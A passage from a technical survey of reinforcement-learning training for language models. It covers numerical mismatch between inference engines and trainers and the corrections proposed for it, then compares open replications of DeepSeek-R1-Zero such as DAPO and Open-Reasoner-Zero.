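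To find the cause of the failure in the second row, the developers ran the trainer's current weights in bf16 as well as in 32 bits and compared the log-probabilities. The average gap was 0.076 per token, and it was far larger for rare tokens. A gap of 0.25 puts the ratio at 1.28, beyond the usual limit of 1.2, even if the policy hasn't moved. Hugging Face calls this *phantom clipping*. At step 3, when the policy had hardly changed, the clip acted on 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the run with matching precision. (The post's summary puts the lost signal at about 18%, but that counts gaps in both directions, and for any one token the clip works in only one.)

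The developers confirmed the explanation by widening the clip range so far that nothing was clipped. The policy then learned the task even though the gap remained. It also learned when they set every ratio to 1, as recomputation does on the first update. But this test ran for only 100 steps, while the VeXact comparison ran for well over a thousand, so it doesn't show that recomputation is safe.

The same rounding differences do little harm in supervised fine-tuning, because the loss has no importance ratio or clip and the training text doesn't depend on whether the last update helped. In reinforcement learning, a policy that hasn't improved generates the same poor rollouts again.

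### Which runs fail and which survive

Whether a model collapses doesn't seem to depend only on whether it is mixture-of-experts or dense. *Relax* (2026), a paper on another training framework, reports runs with the same model that collapsed in the VeXact comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same mathematics dataset. In some runs, the trainer reused the engine's choice of experts, which cut the mismatch by about 38%. Runs with and without this reuse followed the same reward curve. The table lists results without a correction for the mismatch.

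| Policy | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard mathematics, up to 20,480 tokens | Got worse after step 280 | VeXact comparison |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard mathematics | No visible harm | *Relax* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | School mathematics | No collapse, little gain | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B, dense | Hard mathematics | Unstable | Yao, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B, dense | School mathematics | Possibly negligible harm | Yao, Liu and colleagues |
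| Qwen3-1.7B, dense | Mathematics, up to 8,192 tokens | Reward fell to 0.4 or below | VeXact comparison |
| Qwen3-0.6B, dense, FP8 rollouts | Arithmetic puzzles | 26.4% correct, against 46.5% with bf16 rollouts | Li, Zhou and Lan |

Hard problems with long responses seem to be riskier than school mathematics. But difficulty, response length and the number of training steps tend to rise together, and these experiments didn't vary them separately. The *Relax* runs still had most of their mismatch, so they show only that the mismatch didn't cause an obvious failure, not that it did no harm. A short test proves little either way, since the large model in the VeXact comparison trained normally for 280 steps before its reward began to fall.

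The mismatch can also lower scores without causing a collapse. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on school mathematics with three random seeds. The model's average score on five tests rose from 28.9% to 31.0% without a correction and to 34.8% with theirs. The problem would have been invisible without this comparison, since the uncorrected scores still rose modestly.

The evidence on 8-bit rollouts is mixed. The FP8 run in the table lost 20 points in 40 steps, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that FP8 rollouts worked well on dense models. It also describes four failed attempts to use FP8 rollouts with a 30B mixture-of-experts model in verl. Those runs hit memory limits or matrix sizes the format couldn't handle, and none trained long enough to collapse, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the mismatch is harmful.

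The size of the gap does not reliably predict how much it harms training. In Li, Zhou and Lan's FP8 runs, the log-probability differences over a long response added up to 8.9, so the inference engine's and the trainer's probabilities for the whole response differed by a factor of about 7,000. With a suitable correction, the policy still reached 46.5%, the same as with bf16 rollouts.

Few users report this mismatch in public. Pan searched 7,075 issues and discussions opened since January 2025 in seven frameworks and found 48 reports of a training failure. In 12 of them, users blamed the mismatch, the most common cause given. Another 23 described a collapse without giving a cause. Pan treats these counts as lower bounds because the search relied on keywords. A random sample of 250 threads that the keywords had missed contained no failure reports, but a sample that small could miss a rate of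 1%, which would mean about 64 more reports. Users can identify the mismatch only if they have compared the inference engine's probabilities with the trainer's, so some of the 23 unexplained collapses may have had the same cause.

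## How can the training-inference mismatch be removed or corrected?

A developer can make the inference engine and the trainer agree more closely, or adjust the loss to account for their disagreement. Training improves the trainer's version of the policy, but people use the engine's version, and the best weights for one may not be the best for the other. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment gap, and only closer agreement between the engine and the trainer can narrow it.

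### Kernels that always add in the same order

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in a fixed order, however many rollouts the GPU is processing. Thinking Machines described how to build them in 2025. These kernels make an engine's output repeatable, but vLLM's output can still differ from FSDP's. VeXact avoids this mismatch by using the same model code as FSDP. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes the other work this required, including writing new kernels for mixture-of-experts layers and disabling an optimisation that splits the KV cache to speed up attention.

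Splitting a model over more GPUs changes the order of addition again. One solution is to add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Two or four GPUs can then divide this tree of additions at different levels and still get the same total.

*QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that full bitwise agreement causes a twofold slowdown on average, and that generation takes about 70% of training time. If only generation slowed down by that factor, a step would take 1.7 times as long. Kernels that provide bitwise agreement are getting faster, so the twofold estimate may already be too high. For now, an engine like VeXact is probably more useful as a reference for testing than for everyday training.

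### FP16 instead of bf16

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between precision and range. FP16 has three more bits for precision, so its values are eight times closer together, but its largest value is about 65,500, compared with about 10³⁸ for bf16. Small gradients can also round to zero in FP16. Trainers prevent this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards.

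Reinforcement learning needs BF16's wide range less than pretraining does, because the model's numerical values have settled by the time it starts. Qi and colleagues generated answers to competition problems with a 1.5B-parameter model and compared the log-probabilities that the inference engine and the trainer assigned to whole responses. The gap was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

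They then built a training set of 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. None of the problems is too easy or too hard for the model, so a working algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them.

| Method | Precision | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bf16 | 73% in verl, 84% in OAT | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | bf16 | 82% in verl, 88% in OAT | Collapsed |
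| GRPO with masking of whole responses | bf16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 didn't slow training down. Pairing a bf16 trainer with a 32-bit inference engine was also stable, but it made generation nearly three times slower. Once the trainer and the inference engine both used FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training also went better in FP16 than in bf16 with a 14B dense model, a 30B mixture-of-experts model and LoRA.

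Qi and colleagues attribute the difference between 95% and 99% to the deployment gap. They may be right, but the masked run also learned slowly, which could also explain the difference, and their comparison doesn't rule this out.

Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients when they stored the trainer's master weights in FP16 with loss scaling, but not when they used bf16. Their trainer also used 4-bit arithmetic and a different optimiser, so this wasn't a repeat of the same experiment. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that very large models may exceed FP16's range. Still, changing the precision takes a few lines of configuration and doesn't reduce speed, so it seems a sensible first thing to try, with a check for invalid gradients.

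A smaller change is to compute only the output layer in 32 bits, as MiniMax did for its M1 model. Qi and colleagues judge this insufficient to prevent collapse. The reason is fairly clearly that the output layer's inputs already contain the rounding errors from all the earlier layers.

### Replaying the engine's choices

In a mixture-of-experts model, the trainer can reuse the experts that the engine chose. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced this as Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. During generation, the engine records which experts it used for each token in every layer. The trainer then sends each token through the same experts, and gradients can still flow through the router. DeepSeek used the same idea for V3.2 and called it Keep Routing.

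The records take up a lot of space. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts in each of 48 layers, which makes 384 choices to record per token. At one byte per choice, 512 rollouts of 20,000 tokens need about 4 GB, and the framework must move it all from the engine to the trainer. *Relax* reports that replay lengthened a training step by 32% in verl but by only 1.9% in Relax, which copies the records while other work runs.

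*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* calls routing differences the primary source of instability in reinforcement learning for mixture-of-experts models, and reports that routing replay stabilised training. In the *Relax* runs, however, replay left the reward curve unchanged. FP16 also made training of a 30B mixture-of-experts model more stable, so routing differences may often be the most damaging effect of rounding errors rather than a separate cause of instability.

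DeepSeek handles top-p sampling similarly. The engine records which tokens the sampling rule excluded, and the trainer excludes the same ones before it computes probabilities. Researchers can avoid this kind of mismatch by sampling from the full distribution, as Li, Zhou and Lan do.

### Quantised rollouts with a quantised trainer

Storing the engine's weights in 4 bits speeds up generation but makes the mismatch much larger. QaRL reduces the mismatch by giving the trainer the same rounding errors. The trainer keeps its master weights in bf16, rounds them to 4 bits for the forward pass, and sends those rounded weights to the engine. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats it as if it had left each weight unchanged.

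Gu and colleagues compared this with ordinary bf16 training and with 4-bit rollouts alone. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | bf16 throughout | 4-bit rollouts only | QaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

On the 30B model, QaRL trained 1.3 times as fast as bf16, while training with 4-bit rollouts alone was 1.4 times as fast. Losing 0.9 points could be acceptable for that speedup, but losing 2.9 points on the 8B model looks less attractive.

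QaRL also changes the loss to handle the garbled, repetitive tokens that 4-bit models sometimes produce in long responses. These tokens have low probabilities, so a small change in probability can produce a large importance ratio. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 2.5. PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, so Gu and colleagues add one. They also drop whole responses whose average ratio is too far from 1.

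The second change, the new loss, seems to matter at least as much as the first. On three of the benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 49.2 with 4-bit rollouts alone, 52.1 after adding the new loss, and 54.2 after also quantising the trainer. The loss therefore accounts for 2.9 of the five points recovered, although the paper presents matching the two programs as the fundamental solution.

### Capping or dropping large weights

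When some mismatch remains, the trainer can reweight the tokens. The correct weight for a token, given the text before it, is

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{tr}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{eng}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

which is the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, both with the weights that produced the rollout. *Truncated importance sampling* limits this weight to a maximum $C$ and multiplies the usual PPO or GRPO term by it:

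$$\min(w_t,C)\cdot\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio that the trainer recomputes. The trainer treats $w_t$ as a constant when computing gradients. *Masked importance sampling* leaves $w_t$ unchanged up to $C$ and sets it to zero above $C$.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The engine gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the trainer gives them 0.5 each. Both have an advantage of +1, so on average the update should be zero. With $C=2$, the first token has a weight of 0.56 and the second, which should have a weight of 5, exceeds the limit. The table shows the gradient on the first token's logit:

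| Correction | Average gradient | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Exact weights | 0 | 0.69 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Masked above 2 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

Exact weights remove the bias but make single samples much noisier, because the rare token counts five times whenever it appears. Capping the weights removes most of the noise but brings back some of the bias. More data can average out noise but not bias, and a biased update also changes the policy that generates the next batch.

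Even exact token weights correct only for the choice of the next token, not for the text before it, which the trainer's version of the policy might have produced more or less often. A complete correction multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a response, but the variance of that product grows quickly with the response's length. If the log-weights are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effective sample size is about 67% of the batch at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it is under 2%, so a batch of 512 rollouts provides about as much information as nine.

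The stable bf16 run in the FP16 experiments used this product, with masking when it exceeded 3. It learned slowly because the products still varied widely. Training with capped token weights was faster at first but then collapsed.

### A cap that depends on confidence

A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens very differently. Yu and colleagues write the weight as

$$w=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$$

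where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the two programs in log-odds. With a gap of 1, a token with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 1.86, while one with $p=0.99$ has a weight of only 1.02. For the second token to reach a cap of 2, the engine's probability would have to be below 0.5. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens, even though the measured gaps were about the same size at every level of confidence.

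Yu and colleagues instead cap the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which puts the same limit on $\varepsilon$ for every token. They call this calibrated importance sampling. Among the methods they tested, it had the best average on all three of their mixture-of-experts models.

That result depends on a floor in the code, which keeps $1-p$ from falling below 0.005 in the cap. The floor is needed because the cap for very confident tokens otherwise comes so close to 1 that it acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Without it, the average for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B was 29.0%, worse than with no correction.

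### The combination that came closest to VeXact

With VeXact, researchers can check how close a corrected training run comes to one with no numerical mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares four versions of GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. All four discard a whole response when its mismatch is too large, and two also cap the token weights at 2.

The two methods that cap the weight followed VeXact's reward curve most closely. Unlike bypass, a capped weight corrects the mismatch at each token without triggering PPO's clip. Discarding responses helps with long texts, where many small mismatches add up.

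Measuring the mismatch by comparing the trainer with the engine at the old weights worked better than comparing the current policy with the engine. The second comparison also includes changes from ordinary learning. The choice between the $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimators for the score made little difference.

The paper gives a limit of 0.001 for discarding a response, and its printed formula sums the score over the response's tokens. With $k_3$, a single token with a log-probability gap of 0.045 would exceed that limit, and much larger gaps are common. The limit looks more suitable for a per-token average, so anyone copying it should check whether their code computes a sum or an average. The comparison covers one small model on mathematics, and the paper says that choosing such limits is still largely guesswork without a reference like VeXact.

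### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, remove the bias without importance weights. They divide the average update at one point in a text into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

where $q$ is the engine's distribution over the next token, $R$ the reward or advantage, and $s$ the score, which is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token. The covariance records which tokens led to better rewards. The other term is the drift, and it depends only on the average reward. When the average reward is positive, it pulls the trainer towards the engine.

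Imitating a fixed model is harmless, and supervised fine-tuning routinely does it. But the inference engine gets its weights from the trainer, so its model also changes at each synchronisation, with its rounding errors added again. The trainer can therefore keep updating toward the engine's model without ever matching it.

Score centering subtracts the average score under the engine, $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$, from every score. In the two-token example, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and their average is 0.4. Subtracting it gives 0.1 and −0.9, which average to zero under the engine and have a variance of 0.09, no higher than without a correction. But the covariance between scores and advantages is still computed under the engine's distribution. If the first token had an advantage of +1 and the second had 0, the correct average gradient would be 0.25. Score centering would give 0.09, which is in the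 right direction but too small.

Computing the average score exactly requires the engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take 20 TB. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. This worked as well as the full calculation.

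They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with increasingly coarse engines:

| Engine | No correction | Truncated weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | Stable, 58% | Similar | Similar |
| The same with a 4-bit KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The clear advantage appears only in the last row, a setting that few people would choose. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe because milder ones didn't show a clear difference between the methods in runs they could afford. They expect a mild mismatch to do similar damage over more steps, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

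Papers also disagree about how much time this adds. Marek and Ryabinin report less than 1%, using an engine they wrote themselves. Li, Zhou and Lan used vLLM and found that reporting the top 128 tokens roughly doubled generation time, from 6.7 to 14.7 seconds. The whole step took only 17% longer than with truncated weights, because their responses were short and generation was a small part of each step. The slowdown would be much more noticeable with long reasoning traces.

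### Numerical error and stale weights need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the gap between the trainer and the engine into two parts that add up exactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{eng}}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{tr}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{tr}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{eng}}}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

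Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.18 with the same weights, and the trainer gives it 0.27 after several updates. The lag is log(0.27/0.18) = 0.41, the discrepancy is log(0.18/0.20) = −0.11, and their sum is log(0.27/0.20) = 0.30.

The software and the number format cause the discrepancy, so it hardly changes as the policy learns. The lag comes from policy updates and grew a hundredfold during training.

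Lag can also make itself worse. Suppose a bad token had probability 0.10 in the engine, and training has already lowered it to 0.02. The current policy would produce the token only a fifth as often, but the old rollouts still contain it at the old rate. Score centering gives each occurrence full weight, so the next update lowers the probability too much, and the lag grows. An importance weight of 0.2 would prevent this.

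The experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. One engine used 8-bit numbers, and another kept the starting weights for the whole run. The table gives test accuracy after 40 steps. The starting model scored 8.2%, and a run with neither problem scored 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
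| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Score centering fully restored accuracy with the 8-bit engine, but with stale weights, accuracy ended barely above the starting model's. Marek and Ryabinin had found the same pattern and recommend combining the two corrections when the weights are stale.

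Training with importance weights can also fail. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with truncated importance weights began to deteriorate at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half, and ended at 0.5% accuracy. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose a method that centres the discrepancy, clips the lag, and copies fresh model weights to the inference engine whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. This method reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh rollouts.

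The main runs lasted 40 steps on one task, with models of at most 1.7B parameters and a test of 64 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gap seen on the smallest model disappeared, at least in accuracy, in single runs on Qwen3-8B with stale weights: score centering reached 51.4%, truncated weights 51.0%, both together 51.8% and the new method 49.6%.

Most frameworks also refresh the engine far more often than this. In a more realistic test, with the engine at most four updates behind, truncated weights gave 52.9% and the new method 55.9%, again from single runs. The new method took 80 seconds per step, compared with 44 for truncated weights. In the main experiments, copying the weights after every step took only 1.2 seconds and was faster and better than any correction in that set-up. The corrections make more sense for large asynchronous systems, which would otherwise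 have to wait for long rollouts.

Tasks that take many actions add another difficulty, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, and old rollouts show only what the old policy did. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the one that generated the data. Combined with truncated weights, this improved the score on AppWorld, a tool-use benchmark, by 14.3% over score centering. On the game BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best other method, though a ratio that large can mean the other methods had hardly learned the game.

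### What the frameworks offer

Truncated importance sampling spread quickly. By late August 2025, the same month in which Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed it for this problem, developers had added it to slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF. Other remedies depend more on the framework and the model:

| Remedy | Where people have used it |
|---|---|
| FP16 for both programs | verl and OAT, and Relax supports FP16 training |
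| Replaying expert choices | verl and Relax |
| Bitwise agreement | VeXact, which works with verl and FSDP |
| Capping or masking by token or response | ms-swift, off by default |

Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, from the ms-swift documentation, describes four modes, which cap or mask weights for either single tokens or whole responses. The default limit is 2 in every mode. That is a common choice for tokens, but for whole responses ms-swift uses the average weight per token, not the product. This average would exceed 2 only if the training and inference programs differed by more than 0.69 in log-probability per token on average, which is over 30 times the gap of 0.02 that Li, Zhou and Lan measured with 8-bit rollouts. At the default limit, the whole-response modes would therefore almost never have any effect.

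ms-swift also has a rule from DeepSeek-V3.2, again off by default. It discards a response only if its advantage is negative and the current policy now gives it a much lower average log-probability than when the engine generated it. Good responses stay in the batch however old they are.

Users who don't want to change the loss can still have ms-swift log the effective sample size and the gap between the training and inference programs. In Qi and colleagues' bf16 runs, the gap grew before every collapse, so a growing gap is a reason to stop and try one of these remedies before the reward falls.

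## What did the open replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero show?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a language model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. It used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Fixed rules rewarded responses for a correct final answer and for the required format. As training went on, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote longer responses and solved more problems. Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so DeepSeek added supervised stages to make R1.

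DeepSeek released the weights but not the training code, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the training data as coming from unknown sources. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment had to supply their own code and data. Few outsiders could train a model as large as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek had also tried the method on the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47% on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Several replications took that score as their target.

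### The main replications

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was online by 24 January, four days after R1. It used verl to train small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a number puzzle. The example command for a 3B model needs only two GPUs. Liu and colleagues list TinyZero among the projects that reproduced the growth in response length, but results on Countdown can't show how well the method works on competition mathematics.

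The next runs did use competition mathematics. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models with nearly the same settings to test whether the effect depended on Qwen. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both started from Qwen2.5-32B and tried to reach DeepSeek's 47%. Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero with Dr. GRPO, their corrected version of GRPO.

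| Run | Framework | Base model | Algorithm | Training problems | Compute | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, largest model | verl | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, small KL penalty | About 8,000 | 8,192 rollouts per step | 27.2%, average of 32 answers |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Modified OpenRLHF | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO, no KL penalty | 129,000 | 1,200 steps of 8,192 rollouts | 48.1%, average of 16 |
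| DAPO | verl | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO, no KL penalty | 17,000 | 8,192 rollouts per step | 50%, average of 32 |
| Oat-Zero | Oat | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr. GRPO, no KL penalty | MATH, levels 3 to 5 | 27 hours on eight A100s | 43.3% |

The first three runs all generated 8,192 rollouts per step, as DeepSeek did for R1, but divided them differently among prompts. SimpleRL-Zoo sampled 8 rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, DAPO 16 for each of 512, and Open-Reasoner-Zero 64 for each of 128. Neither the DAPO paper nor the Open-Reasoner-Zero paper gives a GPU count, so readers can't work out the cost of repeating either run.

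Hugging Face also began Open-R1 in January 2025, and Hu and colleagues included its OpenR1-Math-220k dataset in their training set. Open-R1 had found that Chinese problems lowered the quality of supervised training because the questions were simpler. Hu and colleagues followed up with their own test, in which training on English problems alone was more stable and gave a better model.

### How DAPO went from 30 to 50

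The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, first ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and got 30%, far below DeepSeek's 47%. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. They then added five changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 | – |
| Overlong filtering added | 36 | 6 |
| Clip-higher added | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment added | 41 | 3 |
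| Token-level loss added | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling added | 50 | 8 |

*Overlong filtering* excludes from the loss the tokens of rollouts that reach the maximum length. The framework cuts these rollouts off before they give a final answer, so they normally get the same reward as a wrong answer, even if the reasoning was sound.

*Clip-higher* raises PPO's upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, and the policy soon writes nearly identical responses to the same prompt. *DAPO* calls this *entropy collapse* (entropy measures how spread out the token probabilities are). Because gains compound, a token that gained the maximum each time would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 16 rounds of generation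 with the new limit, instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

*Soft overlong punishment* penalizes responses as they approach the length limit. In DAPO's settings, responses of up to 16,384 tokens get no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows steadily, reaching 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 1 at the maximum of 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens ends up with 0.5.

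The *token-level loss* averages over all tokens instead of within each response first. *DAPO* reports that it helped stability more than the score.

*Dynamic sampling* removes prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since GRPO can't learn from them. The framework keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of useful ones. If 40% of prompts were useless, it would have to sample about 850 to fill a batch of 512. According to *DAPO*, this hardly lengthened training overall, because the longest rollouts dominate generation time and the policy needed fewer steps.

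The table is a useful record of what one team did, but it's weaker evidence about each change, because every gain depends on what the team had already added. The scores are averages over 960 answers (32 for each of 30 problems). Chance in the sampling alone can move such an average by a point or more, so the gains of one and two points may not be real. Retraining would add more variation. The eight-point gain from dynamic sampling is harder to dismiss as chance. But in a separate test on a simpler set-up, the team found that dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner, so it's less clear whether it improves final performance or only speeds up training.

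DAPO also used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one problem had the answer $11-2\sqrt6$. The new version says the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt n$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19. A verifier can check 19 without parsing square roots. The ablation table doesn't measure how much this helped.

### Plain PPO reached about the same score

Hu and colleagues got 48.1% from the same base model with none of the five changes. They used ordinary PPO with a critic and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They call their model better than DeepSeek's 32B model, but "as good as" would be fairer, because the margins are only 1.1 points on AIME 2024, 0.6 on MATH-500 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

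DAPO's changes could still be useful, because several of them fix problems that Open-Reasoner-Zero's set-up mostly didn't have. DAPO updates the policy 16 times on each batch of rollouts, so clipping affects the updates. Open-Reasoner-Zero updates it only once, so the importance ratio is always 1 and clip-higher would have no effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero also samples 64 rollouts per problem, compared with DAPO's 16, which makes groups where every rollout fails rarer. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail in 44% of groups, while all 64 fail in about 4%.

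The critic helps here too. Hu and colleagues set both of PPO's discounting constants, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, to 1. The terms in the advantage formula then cancel in pairs and leave

$$\hat A_t=R-V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ the critic's prediction at that token. A rollout can teach the policy something even if all the others in its group got the same reward, as long as the critic expected something else. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, a common choice in other fields, made training slower and less stable. The reason is probably the length of the responses. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives the final reward with a weight of only 0.006, and everything else it learns must come through the critic.

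Hu and colleagues filtered their problems by difficulty before training, which partly substitutes for dynamic sampling. For the last 100 steps, they trained on about 13,000 problems that the policy had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. They also tested a KL penalty on the 7B model, in the reward and in the loss, and training went best without either.

DAPO highlights that it needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, and Open-Reasoner-Zero that it needed a tenth as many. These figures are a poor guide to efficiency because, as Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* points out, steps aren't comparable when batch sizes, updates per batch and data differ. By a rough calculation, Open-Reasoner-Zero took a fifth as many steps as DAPO but generated perhaps three times as many rollouts. If its 1,200 steps are a tenth of DeepSeek's, DAPO took about 6,000. DAPO counts each update as a step,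 and at 16 updates per batch, 6,000 updates come to 375 rounds of generation, or about 3 million rollouts before dynamic sampling discards any. Open-Reasoner-Zero generated nearly 10 million.

### How much did the framework matter?

Several of the runs share a base model, so their scores can be roughly compared. Each score is an average over several answers per problem. The PipelineRL run is the one on 17,000 problems described in the discussion of asynchronous training.

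| Base model | Run | Framework | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | verl | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Modified OpenRLHF | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PipelineRL | PipelineRL | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleRL-Zoo | verl | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO's GRPO baseline | verl | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Modified OpenRLHF | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | verl | 50 |

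The two best 32B runs finished two points apart despite using different frameworks and algorithms, while SimpleRL-Zoo and DAPO finished 23 points apart in the same framework. SimpleRL-Zoo used half as many problems, and easier ones, and limited each rollout to 8,192 tokens instead of DAPO's 20,480. I expect these differences explain most of the gap, but nobody varied them one at a time. The algorithm seems to matter less than people assumed in early 2025. When Zeng and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO on the same model in verl, the final scores were close, with GRPO slightly ahead.

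The evaluations differ as well. DAPO's team sampled test answers with a top-p of 0.7, which probably raises the average, while Zeng and colleagues used 0.95. Oat-Zero's 43.3% is 13 problems out of 30, which suggests one answer per problem. Zeng and colleagues used verl to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on much the same problems and got 40%, or 12 out of 30. This is about the closest these projects come to running one recipe in two frameworks, and the scores differ by one problem. But when Zeng and colleagues averaged over 32 answers, the same model's score fell from 40% to 24%, so Oat-Zero's score shouldn't be compared with DAPO's 50%.

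Stricter comparisons of frameworks come from experiments that weren't replications of R1-Zero. In Limozin and colleagues' supervised runs, OpenRLHF matched verl after they fixed OpenRLHF's bugs. In Qi and colleagues' bf16 runs, GRPO's best training accuracy was 11 points higher in OAT than in verl, but both runs later collapsed, so the gap may reflect when each run failed. A working framework seems to have very little effect on results by itself, but a faulty or unstable one can lower them by more than the gains most papers claim.

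A framework's defaults can also set part of the recipe without anyone noticing. Zeng and colleagues mention in a footnote that their GRPO loss did not divide by the length of each response, which was verl's default, so they had one of DAPO's five changes from the start.

### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

The basic effect replicated well. Zeng and colleagues trained ten models on only about 8,000 problems each, and accuracy rose in all of them. The average over six mathematics tests went from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 27.6 to 49.6 for Mistral-Small-24B, and from 45.9 to 61.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Responses grew longer in every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens.

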